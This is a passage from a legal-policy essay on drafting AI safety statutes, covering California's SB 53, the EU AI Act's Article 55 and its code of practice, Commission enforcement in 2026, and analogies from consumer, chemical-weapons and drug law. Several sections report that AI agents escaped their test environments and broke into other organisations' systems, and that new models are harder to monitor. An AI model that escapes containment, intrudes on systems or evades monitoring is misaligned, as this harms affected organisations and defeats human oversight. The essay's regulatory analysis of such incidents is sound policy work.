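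If the company's own plan is the only standard, even an honest auditor can judge only whether the company followed it. She can report that the company ran 18 of the 20 tests it promised, but she can't fail a competitor for promising only five. A clean audit of a weak plan may even do harm if the public takes it to mean that the model is safe. Audits therefore add most where the statute also contains an outside standard, such as the original RAISE Act's requirement of reasonable protections.

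SB 813 raises a different problem, because passing an audit can also change the standard of care a company must meet. As state senator Jerry McNerney first proposed the bill in 2025, private organisations approved by the state would have certified AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The certifier's judgement would then have partly replaced the court's. Anyone using SB 813 as a model should check whether the final text keeps this protection. Without it, certification is only evidence, and a court can still decide that a certified developer was careless. A drafter who wants to reward certification but leave that decision to the court could make certification relevant but not conclusive, as SB 1047 would have done with a developer's safety protocol.

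## Giving an open duty content through a code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, regardless of what is in their own safety plans. A company that writes a weak plan and follows it may therefore break Article 55, even though it has probably complied with SB 53. Because Article 55 sets out the duty in only a few lines, the EU had independent experts write a code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, turns the duty into steps that a company can take and a regulator can check.

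### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1) gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four obligations:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document the tests
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it
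- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack

The duty to assess and mitigate is the open one. It specifies no particular capability or kind of attack, and no minimum number of deaths.

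The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds reporting deadlines: two days for a disruption of that kind, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A serious breach includes the theft of a model's weights, so a company following the code would have to report such a theft even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if somebody was.

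### Which models and which risks

A provider can contest the presumption that the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. It can therefore extend the duty to a model that was cheap to train but turns out to be dangerous, which California's agency could not have done under SB 1047. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the provider. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

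The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) narrows the duty much more than the threshold does. A risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
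- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products.

A scam email that older models could write just as well probably doesn't meet the first condition, however many people are cheated. But the definition doesn't require deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and it isn't limited to weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape control.

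The condition about capabilities could exclude a risk even as that risk gets worse. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can help a novice make a certain toxin, and that by 2028 cheap ones can too. Read literally, the condition would no longer be met, because the risk would not be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A court would probably resist that reading, and the code avoids the problem for chemical weapons by naming them, but the problem remains for unnamed risks. A drafter could solve it by providing that a risk, once systemic, stays systemic until the regulator decides otherwise.

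### A new hazard goes through the code

Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at chemistry. Someone with a little laboratory training could use it to invent recreational drugs that are far more addictive than existing ones and that no drug law bans by name. Whenever a government outlawed one compound, dealers could switch to another.

SB 53 would not cover this hazard, because the drugs are not weapons and the deaths would not come from a single incident. The code does not name it either. It lists chemical attacks and accidents, but selling an addictive drug is neither.

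The code first requires the company to search for risks of five broad types, which match the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition. The company must consider past incidents, near misses, similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific advisers. The code's examples range from major accidents to discrimination and the concentration of power, and none mentions drugs. But they are only examples. The new drugs threaten public health, so the risk belongs on the company's list. (The attack on passenger trains, which SB 53 misses, would be easier to spot, because the examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure.)

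The company then checks the risk against the legal definition. If an older model could design the drugs equally well, the company can drop the risk at this point. Suppose only the newest models can. Widespread addiction is a foreseeable harm to public health, and anyone with access to the model or a product built on it could cause that harm, so the risk is systemic. The company then has to write scenarios of how the harm might happen.

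All of this depends on somebody noticing the hazard. The code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but only as part of analysing risks the company has already identified. A chemist testing whether the model helps with nerve agents might well discover that it can design drugs, and the company would then have to add the new risk. If nobody finds it despite a thorough search, the company has probably followed the code.

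To analyse the risk, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". The code therefore leaves the company to judge the probability that was missing from Learned Hand's formula. It requires the company to write down its judgement and reasons before anything has gone wrong, so that a regulator can challenge them without hindsight.

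The company then sets criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, it might decide that a model is too dangerous to release without strong safeguards if it can complete 30% of a set of expert drug-design tasks. The code also requires a safety margin, because tests may understate what a model can do and users may later find ways to improve the model. With a margin of ten percentage points, a model that scores 23% counts as having reached the 30% tier.

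The company may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. As written, this rule is close to the release bans that Newsom vetoed and New York repealed, and it goes further in one respect because it can also stop development. Unlike with those bans, the company's own criteria determine when the rule applies.

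In this case the company might train the model to refuse requests for new drugs, filter its answers, and open its chemistry functions only to vetted laboratories. These safeguards have to work even when users try to trick or retrain the model. The company also needs security that can keep out at least a group roughly equivalent to ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, because anyone who stole the model could remove its refusals.

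By the time it releases the model, the company must send the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report describes which risks the company found and how it looked for them, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After release, the company must monitor how people use the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to one already accepted as safe.

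### The risks that every signatory must treat

The code names four risks that a signatory must identify and analyse for every covered model, regardless of which risks it finds on its own. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

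| | The four named risks | Any other systemic risk, such as the new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| When the company must deal with it | Always | If the company's search identifies it |
| Criteria for acceptance | Measurable tiers | Measurable tiers, or other suitable criteria if tiers do not fit |
| Analysis, safeguards and the decision to proceed | Required | Required |

So an unlisted risk gets nearly the same treatment as a listed one once the company has found it. The list protects against companies that don't look for a risk or that decide too readily that it isn't systemic. Samwald and colleagues also wrote into the code that signatories must read it in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so a company that relied on a gap in the examples would be going against the code it had signed.

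### The fight over which risks were compulsory

The most political question in the drafting was which risks to put on the compulsory list. Earlier drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, dropped that risk and moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy to a separate list for companies to consider.

That month a group of lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The group included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators. They objected that the draft made assessing and mitigating these risks voluntary, although Parliament and the member states had agreed on a law that covered them. They considered it undemocratic for a code to narrow a statute in this way.

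The Act's text supported them. Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside public health and security, and recital 110 in the preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. A code that helps companies comply with the Act therefore cannot make addressing these risks optional.

The case for a shorter list also starts from Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. But a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. Other EU laws already deal with discrimination and privacy. Tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, though imperfect, are more developed than tests of whether it damages democracy. If providers had to produce tiers and thresholds for every social harm, they might produce a lot of paperwork and give less attention to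 the dangers they could measure.

These are good reasons not to require measurable tiers for every risk to fundamental rights, but they don't justify letting a company avoid considering those risks. The final code comes close to that position. Companies must search for all five types of risk, and the examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and non-consensual intimate images. They have to take a risk through the remaining steps only if they conclude that it is systemic.

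The lawmakers did not get discrimination back on the compulsory list. But when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks in its description of what providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider that never looked for such threats would have a hard time defending itself.

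### What following the code proves

A company can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55, but the code's opening page states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code therefore gives less protection than a safe harbour or the presumption in Colorado's original act. Under Article 55, a company is presumed to comply only if it meets a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that the Commission has formally requested and published), and only so far as that standard covers the duty.

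The weaker effect is an advantage when a hazard is unforeseen. If the company with the chemistry model had failed to consider a suspicious result in its files but otherwise followed every step of the code, the Commission could still find a breach of Article 55. A full safe harbour would have limited the duty to what the code covers, excluding any hazard its drafters had not foreseen.

Providers can refuse to sign the code, but they still owe the duty. They must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means, which could be quite different from the code's if they work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other providers to expect more requests for information.

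Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, as PPC Land reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Kaplan's second complaint was at least formally right, since Article 55 does not mention safety margins, random samples of test outputs or the independence of risk managers. But Meta can replace any of these with something equally good, whereas a signatory has agreed to use them. The main disadvantage of refusing to sign is that Meta has to persuade the Commission from scratch that it complies.

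### Who decides what is acceptable

The code leaves the most important judgement to the provider, which chooses its own tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable in each, and determines whether its model passes. A provider that wanted to release the drug-designing model could raise its threshold from 30% to 60%, and a score of 23% would no longer be close to it.

Defenders of the code can reply that the company, unlike one in California, must justify its threshold to a regulator who can reject it. The AI Office receives the safety plan and the model report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The plan must be at least state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers. If competitors find a better way of testing for drug design, the company's old method may no longer be good enough. A vague plan, which SB 53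 tends to reward, does not comply with the code.

The reply is right about the law, but the timetable weakens it. A company must approve its safety plan at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and then has five business days to send the plan to the AI Office. The Office may therefore have only about a week with a new plan before release. The report applying the plan to the model is due on the day of release, though the Office can accept it up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The company doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model, and the Office can reject the company's criteria only after release, when the model may already have millions of users.

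It also needs people who can judge whether a threshold is sensible or merely convenient. Some months before the AI Office's powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a report by the Swiss group Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

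In November 2026 Pour Demain, two other advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. That seems right, because the power to reject a company's criteria does little for a regulator that can't check the company's test scores.

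A drafter could keep the flexible method but remove some of the discretion. The statute could require a company to submit its acceptance criteria two or three months before release and let the regulator suspend the release if the criteria are plainly inadequate. It could also let the regulator set minimum tiers for risks that several companies have learned to measure.

### Powers and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 in stages, mostly through the AI Office. Under Article 91 it can require a provider to provide documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, either directly or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary.

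Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest powers, which are to require a provider to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the text enacted in 2024, the Commission can require mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. In the case of the new drugs, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could order safeguards. If the provider offers suitable commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

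The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the provision on fines, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit only for companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is far more than the fines under SB 53. The official text also applies the 3% limit to ignoring information requests or denying access to a model, although Christoph describes a lower maximum of 1% for these.

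The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. This brings a standard of reasonable care into Article 55, which does not mention care. A company that searched diligently and missed the drug hazard would have a good defence against a fine, while one that never tested its model on chemistry would not. The powers in Article 93 do not depend on fault, so the Commission can still act against a dangerous model whose provider did nothing wrong. Drafters who worry about punishing honest mistakes could copy this arrangement, which deals with the ambiguity in SB 1047's release ban.

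Before it fines a provider, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office took its first formal step within a month, sending legally binding requests for information to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

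Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies were asked about copyright and about training-data summaries they had failed to publish, which are obligations under Article 53. A separate set covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not published the names or number of companies that received this second set, though Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Press accounts often mention safety requests to more than 30 companies, which exaggerates how many of the requests concerned Article 55.

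The requests followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronext reported that Commission officials said around the end of July that both companies had told them about their incidents before making them public.

By November Virkkunen was less satisfied. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, as she told Portuguese journalists three days later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission wanted to know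 how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By 4 December 2026 the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine under Article 101. In November Virkkunen was still saying that the Commission could open investigations, and the companies' answers to the August requests were still under review. Some news outlets called this an investigation, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), but the word is too strong if it means formal proceedings. Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether it has rejected any company's criteria for acceptable risk.

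Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and the questions may already have made companies more careful. But the first cases have exposed a dispute about when the duty begins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the Act applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. They can point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

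The official's answer gives the Commission jurisdiction over the summer's incidents, but a duty to take precautions makes little sense if it begins when a model escapes. The company would have had no obligation under Article 55 to build a better test environment beforehand. The Commission has a stronger argument: Article 55 expressly covers risks from *developing* a model, so a company that intends to sell one must manage the dangers of testing it. That argument may still not cover a model that a company builds only for its own use. SB 1047 would have avoided most of this dispute, because its duties began before training and did not depend on a release.

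## Putting a list and a general duty in one statute

When a statute contains both a list and a general duty, the drafter has to decide which a court applies first, what the list is for and who can add to it. Legislators faced these questions long before AI, in European consumer law, the treaty on chemical weapons and British drug law. Their answers differed, and some of the results are now known.

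### A blacklist in front of a general clause

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to treat consumers unfairly. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that a product cures an illness. For every other practice, a court or regulator applies open tests. The European Court of Justice's *VTB-VAB v Total Belgium and Galatea v Sanoma* (2009) quotes the relevant articles, which amount to three steps:

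1. Check the list. A listed practice is unfair, and nobody has to prove that it influenced a customer.
2. If the practice is not on the list, ask whether it is misleading or aggressive. It must also be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
3. If it is neither, ask whether it falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour materially.

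Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader, so the third step is close to a duty of reasonable care. The first two steps don't depend on care. In 2013 the Court considered an Austrian travel agency whose brochure promised exclusive access to certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but then gave rooms to a competitor. The Court held that if the claim was misleading, the agency's diligence made no difference. Someone drafting an AI law that puts specific bans before a duty of care should specify whether a careful company can still break the bans.

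The list began with 31 practices, and the EU can extend it only by revising the Directive. In 2019 the EU added four, including faking reviews and reselling event tickets bought with bots, bringing the total to 35 by EU Monitor's count. A 2024 directive added 12 more, mostly on environmental claims and on products that wear out early or are hard to repair. In principle these have applied since September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*, though Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that some member states were late.

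The first additions took 14 years, but fake reviews were unlawful in the meantime because national authorities could treat them as misleading under the second step. Article 5 of the AI Act had no such fallback for nudification apps.

Manipulative tactics remain common in online shopping despite the open tests. According to the European Commission, more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain them, which costs consumers about €10.3 billion a year (TechCentral.ie, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). The Commission's review found the law broadly effective but increasingly unable to deal with certain digital practices (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In November 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement that keeps the general clause and lists 52 practices, by Jones Day's count (*European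 Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). The proposal would also ban "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that deceive or manipulate people, and gives ten examples.

A longer list may achieve less than the Commission hopes. Since 2005, the list has included falsely claiming that an offer is about to end in order to rush customers into a decision, yet fake countdowns are still among the Commission's main targets. Listing a practice makes a case easier to win, but somebody still has to bring it. It may matter more that the Commission could investigate large cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

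### A list that member states could not extend

Belgium used to ban most combined offers, in which a customer gets one product or benefit for buying another. The European Court of Justice described two disputes over the ban in its press release on the 2009 *VTB-VAB* judgment. VTB, a breakdown company, sued Total Belgium for giving its cardholders three weeks of free breakdown cover whenever they bought at least 25 litres of fuel for a car. A lingerie shop sued the publisher of the magazine *Flair* over a voucher for discounts at various lingerie shops.

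The Court held that the Directive ruled out the Belgian ban. Because the Directive fully harmonised the field, member states could not adopt stricter rules, even to protect consumers better. Its annex was an exhaustive list of the practices that member states could ban without looking at the circumstances, and combined offers were not on it. Belgium's ban had exceptions, but exceptions fixed in advance could not replace an assessment of each offer on its facts.

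A Belgian court could still stop a combined offer if the offer failed the second or third step. But, with some exceptions, Belgium could no longer ban a practice that its own legislators considered harmful. The Directive allows stricter national rules on financial services, and in 2013 the European Court of Justice let Belgium keep its ban on combined offers that include a financial service. States may also ban practices such as soliciting in the street for reasons of taste and decency, under a recital that the Court quoted in a later case.

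The judgment matters to anyone drafting for a union or a federation. If the upper legislature fully harmonises a field (how far the AI Act does so is a separate question), lower legislatures may be unable to ban outright a practice missing from its list. A drafter can avoid this by stating that member states may add entries.

### A treaty that uses its lists for inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows, such as medicine, farming or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. A barrel of chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, which omit it because water companies and factories use it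 in huge amounts.

The treaty does have lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they determine how closely inspectors monitor each chemical. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and it must declare the facilities that make them and let inspectors visit those facilities.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but the treaty's schedules did not list them in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The attack still broke the treaty, because putting a nerve agent on a door handle has no peaceful purpose. The member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first change to the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

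The gap in the schedules did not make it legal to use Novichok, but it left inspectors with less information. A plant making unscheduled chemicals of this type had to be declared only if it produced more than 30 tonnes of one in a year. A laboratory could make enough Novichok to kill many people while producing far less than that.

An AI statute could combine the two in the same way. A general duty would determine what is lawful, and a list of dangerous capabilities would determine which models need outside testing, regular reports or inspection. If the list were out of date, the regulator would have less information, but developers would not be allowed to do anything more. The list of four risks in the EU's code of practice works roughly like this.

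The purpose test is less useful for regulating AI developers, because it covers only people who mean to do harm, and a company that releases a dangerous general-purpose model usually does so to sell subscriptions. Texas's list has the same weakness because it depends on intent. A drafter who borrows the treaty's structure should therefore hold developers to a standard of care and keep the purpose test for people who misuse the models.

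### A general ban on new drugs

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans substances that legislators have listed, individually or by chemical family. For years chemists evaded the ban by slightly altering a molecule, and shops sold the result as a "legal high". The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 made it a crime to supply, for human consumption, any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines.

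The older list remains in force alongside the general ban. The government can move a harmful substance onto the list, which raises the penalties and makes possession a crime everywhere. Under the 2016 Act, possession is a crime only in prisons and other places of custody.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared figures from before and after the ban. In the table, "new drugs" are those the review counted as new psychoactive substances, though its sources define that term slightly differently.

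| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16–59 who used new drugs in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| People aged 16–24 who did so | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Calls from medical staff to the poisons service about new drugs | 464 | 143 |
| Adults starting treatment for them, England | 2,042 | 1,450 |
| Deaths involving them, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving them, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
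| Adults in treatment for them in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Scottish prisoners who reported using them in prison | 11% | 18% |
| Substances identified in the UK for the first time | 8 | 8 |

The ban largely ended open sales. Police forces identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling new drugs, and most British websites that sold them had stopped before the Act took effect. The fall in use among adults is probably real, since other drug use did not fall at the same time. But the ban took effect across the whole country at once, so the Home Office had no comparison group. In Scotland, an enforcement campaign had already ended most of the trade in late 2015.

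The results in Scotland and in prisons were much worse. Most of the extra Scottish deaths involved etizolam, a sedative, usually taken with drugs such as heroin or methadone. Street dealers became an important source of supply. The new drugs also became stronger, though this also happened abroad. Some vulnerable users went back to heroin or cannabis, but nobody could say how many. The review shows that the ban failed to prevent these changes, but not that it caused them.

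It also failed to end what ministers had called a game of "cat and mouse". The Home Office suggests that manufacturers still had reasons to invent new molecules, because the older Act carries heavier penalties and other countries have their own lists to avoid. However, the numbers are too small to prove much, and Welsh laboratory samples suggest that the range of drugs on sale did shrink.

The difference between shops and dealers is the most useful finding for AI. A general rule worked well on visible businesses with something to lose, and the large AI developers are businesses of that kind. It worked badly on people who were already breaking the law, and criminals running a stolen or openly published model will be more like them than like shopkeepers.

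The general ban also shifted work from Parliament to laboratories. Prosecutors must match a suspected drug to a reference sample, and if the compound is new, someone must first test whether it is psychoactive. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide was not psychoactive, and the Court of Appeal did not settle the question until 2018. An AI regulator relying on a general duty would need similar tests and expert witnesses.

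### Clauses that connect the list to the duty

The simplest way to connect the two is a clause stating that the list is not exhaustive. If the list is in section 5 and the general duty is in section 6, the clause could read, "The absence of a use from section 5 is not evidence that the use complies with section 6." A company then can't treat its product's absence from the list as approval. Adding such a clause to Texas's HB 149 would change very little, because the act has no general duty for an unlisted use to breach. The clause also can't override a higher law that makes the list exhaustive, as Belgium found.

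A catch-all clause goes further and adds unnamed conduct to the list, as SB 1047 did for harms "of comparable severity". Courts may read such a clause narrowly. They may also hesitate to approve a fine of 7% of turnover for an unlisted practice, because the company had less warning, even if they would readily uphold an order to stop it.

British drug law gives people less warning about unlisted drugs, so it punishes them less severely than listed ones. Supplying an unlisted psychoactive substance carries up to seven years in prison, while supplying the most serious listed drugs can mean life. An AI statute could allow only an order to stop after a first breach of the general duty, and fines if the company ignores the order. The disadvantage is that companies would gain something by avoiding listed uses, as drug manufacturers perhaps still do by avoiding listed drugs. An order to stop also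 comes too late if the harm kills people the first time it happens, so the regulator should be able to issue one before a system is released.

A safe harbour reassures companies, but it turns the steps it describes into a closed list of what they have to do. The chemical weapons treaty and the British Act show how to limit a safe harbour. The treaty protects research only while the types and quantities of chemicals fit the research. The British Act exempts medicines, and sellers of nitrous oxide claimed the exemption because doctors also use the gas. The Court of Appeal rejected their argument because the canisters were not made for medical use and the sellers supplied them purely for recreation.

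The equivalent for AI might read: "A developer that follows an approved code has met the duty for the hazards that the code addresses, unless it knew or ought to have known that the code's measures were inadequate." If the approved code covered only biological weapons and cyberattacks, the developer whose model turned out to be good at planning attacks on railways would have no safe harbour from a claim about such an attack. The words "ought to have known" are necessary because without them a developer could reduce its liability by running fewer tests. But they also reopen the argument about reasonable care that the company hoped to avoid, so the safe harbour gives it only limited certainty. The approval should expire after a year or two, since a code written for older models may miss what newer ones can do.

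Under EU consumer law, by contrast, a trader that advertises that it follows a code and then breaks it may be acting misleadingly, if the broken commitment was firm and verifiable and the claim is likely to affect what people buy. Aspirational commitments don't count, so this rule, like SB 53, rewards vague promises.

The last device is a power to add entries quickly. British ministers can use a temporary class drug order to put a substance on the older list for 12 months while expert advisers assess its harms. A legislature could give an AI regulator a similar power, but such a power can go unused, as a British case shows. In December 2016 the advisers recommended temporary orders for etizolam and several other drugs. The minister refused because the orders would have removed the drugs from the 2016 Act, which bans possession in prisons. Temporary orders contain no such ban. The drugs were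 listed permanently in June 2017. By then, deaths involving etizolam in Scotland had risen from 100 in the year to April 2016 to 259 in the year to April 2017. Supplying the drug was illegal throughout, so an earlier order might have made no difference.

To avoid the drafting mistake, an AI statute should state that listing a use adds to the general duty and does not replace any part of it. The chemical weapons treaty has a different problem, which is speed. Its short procedure for changing the schedules works only if no state objects, and otherwise the full conference of member states has to decide. In an AI statute, a power to update the list quickly should not depend on the consent of those it is likely to affect.

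### Starting with principles and hardening them into rules

These devices connect a list and a duty at a single point in time. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) instead propose that legislators begin by requiring developers of frontier AI to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. The principles would gradually become rules as good practice emerges and regulators learn. They also recommend that regulators and independent experts closely monitor companies' compliance, and that governments urgently hire people able to do this.

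Under the proposal, a regulator might require a "safety case" before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It might also station staff permanently in developers' offices. Some requirements could be rules from the start, such as which categories of information a developer must report. Schuett and colleagues considered nine safety practices individually. For monitoring misuse, for instance, they would specify how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and let the developer choose the method.

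They set out seven assumptions and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them is wrong. Two of these are that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, and that many safety practices are still immature. The first looks at least as strong in 2026 as in 2024, given that AI agents broke out of their developers' test environments over the summer. The second is now only partly true. The EU's code already contains usable rules, such as its deadlines for reporting incidents. But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods, so a rule that depended on such a measurement would be premature.

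Another assumption is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they have the models, the money and many of the researchers. That is still plausible for training models and testing what they can do. It is less plausible for containing them, because many computer security experts outside the AI companies have long worked on isolating untrusted software. Containment may therefore be ready for firmer rules sooner than training or testing.

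Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause supports that assumption. They admit that this could favour either principles or rules, since a company might abuse the freedom a principle gives it or find a way around a rule. Both approaches therefore need someone outside the company to check compliance.

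The proposal depends most on whether regulators can judge a company's practices. It assumes that they lack expertise and information, but that they can do this better than they can write detailed rules. Both can be true, because finding a flaw in a safety case is easier than writing a general specification for safety, and a regulator can hire outside experts. But nobody has yet shown that a regulator can do it for frontier AI. The European Commission has not publicly rejected any provider's criteria for acceptable risk. In the United States, California's SB 53 adopts the flexible part of the proposal without the supervision that was supposed to justify that flexibility.

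The final assumption is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and very rich. The largest still can, but DeepSeek's cheaply trained V3 suggests that the group may not stay small or uniformly rich. Even a developer that can afford uncertainty may not respond to it with more care, as Craswell and Calfee's model showed.

On this evidence, the case for starting with principles still holds for dangerous capabilities but is weaker for incident reports and security, where workable rules exist. The larger doubt is whether principles will later become specific rules. New York and Colorado both dropped their open standards before anyone had enforced them. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators started with concrete rules and later made them more principle-based.

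A drafter who wants principles to turn into specific rules over time should write that process into the statute. It could require the regulator to review each principle every year and, once several developers have adopted a precaution that independent tests show to work, either propose a rule or publish its reasons for waiting. The principle should stay in force after each new rule is made, so that developers who follow the rule must still deal with dangers the regulator did not foresee.

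## Checking what the finished statute leaves permitted

A drafter can test a finished statute by choosing a harmful use that none of its lists names and asking five questions about it:

1. Does the statute cover the person or company responsible?
2. If so, does a specific ban or a general duty apply to this conduct and this harm?
3. Does any other law apply?
4. Does the statute, or a higher law, block that other law?
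5. Who can act before anyone is hurt?

The answer to the second question shows that the use is allowed only if no other law covers it, or if something blocks the law that does. The fifth question matters even when the use is unlawful, because a law that nobody can enforce in time will not prevent the first death.

### One app in California and the EU

Suppose a start-up sells an app that trains people to sleep less. It runs on a model licensed from a large developer. The app cuts users' sleep a few minutes at a time, down to four and a half hours a night, and tells them that their bodies have adapted. The start-up believes this but has never tested it, and it is false. Some users begin to fall asleep while driving.

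| Question | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the start-up covered? | Not by SB 53, because it has trained no frontier model | Yes, as the provider of an AI system |
| 2. Does a ban or general duty in the AI statute apply? | No | Probably not |
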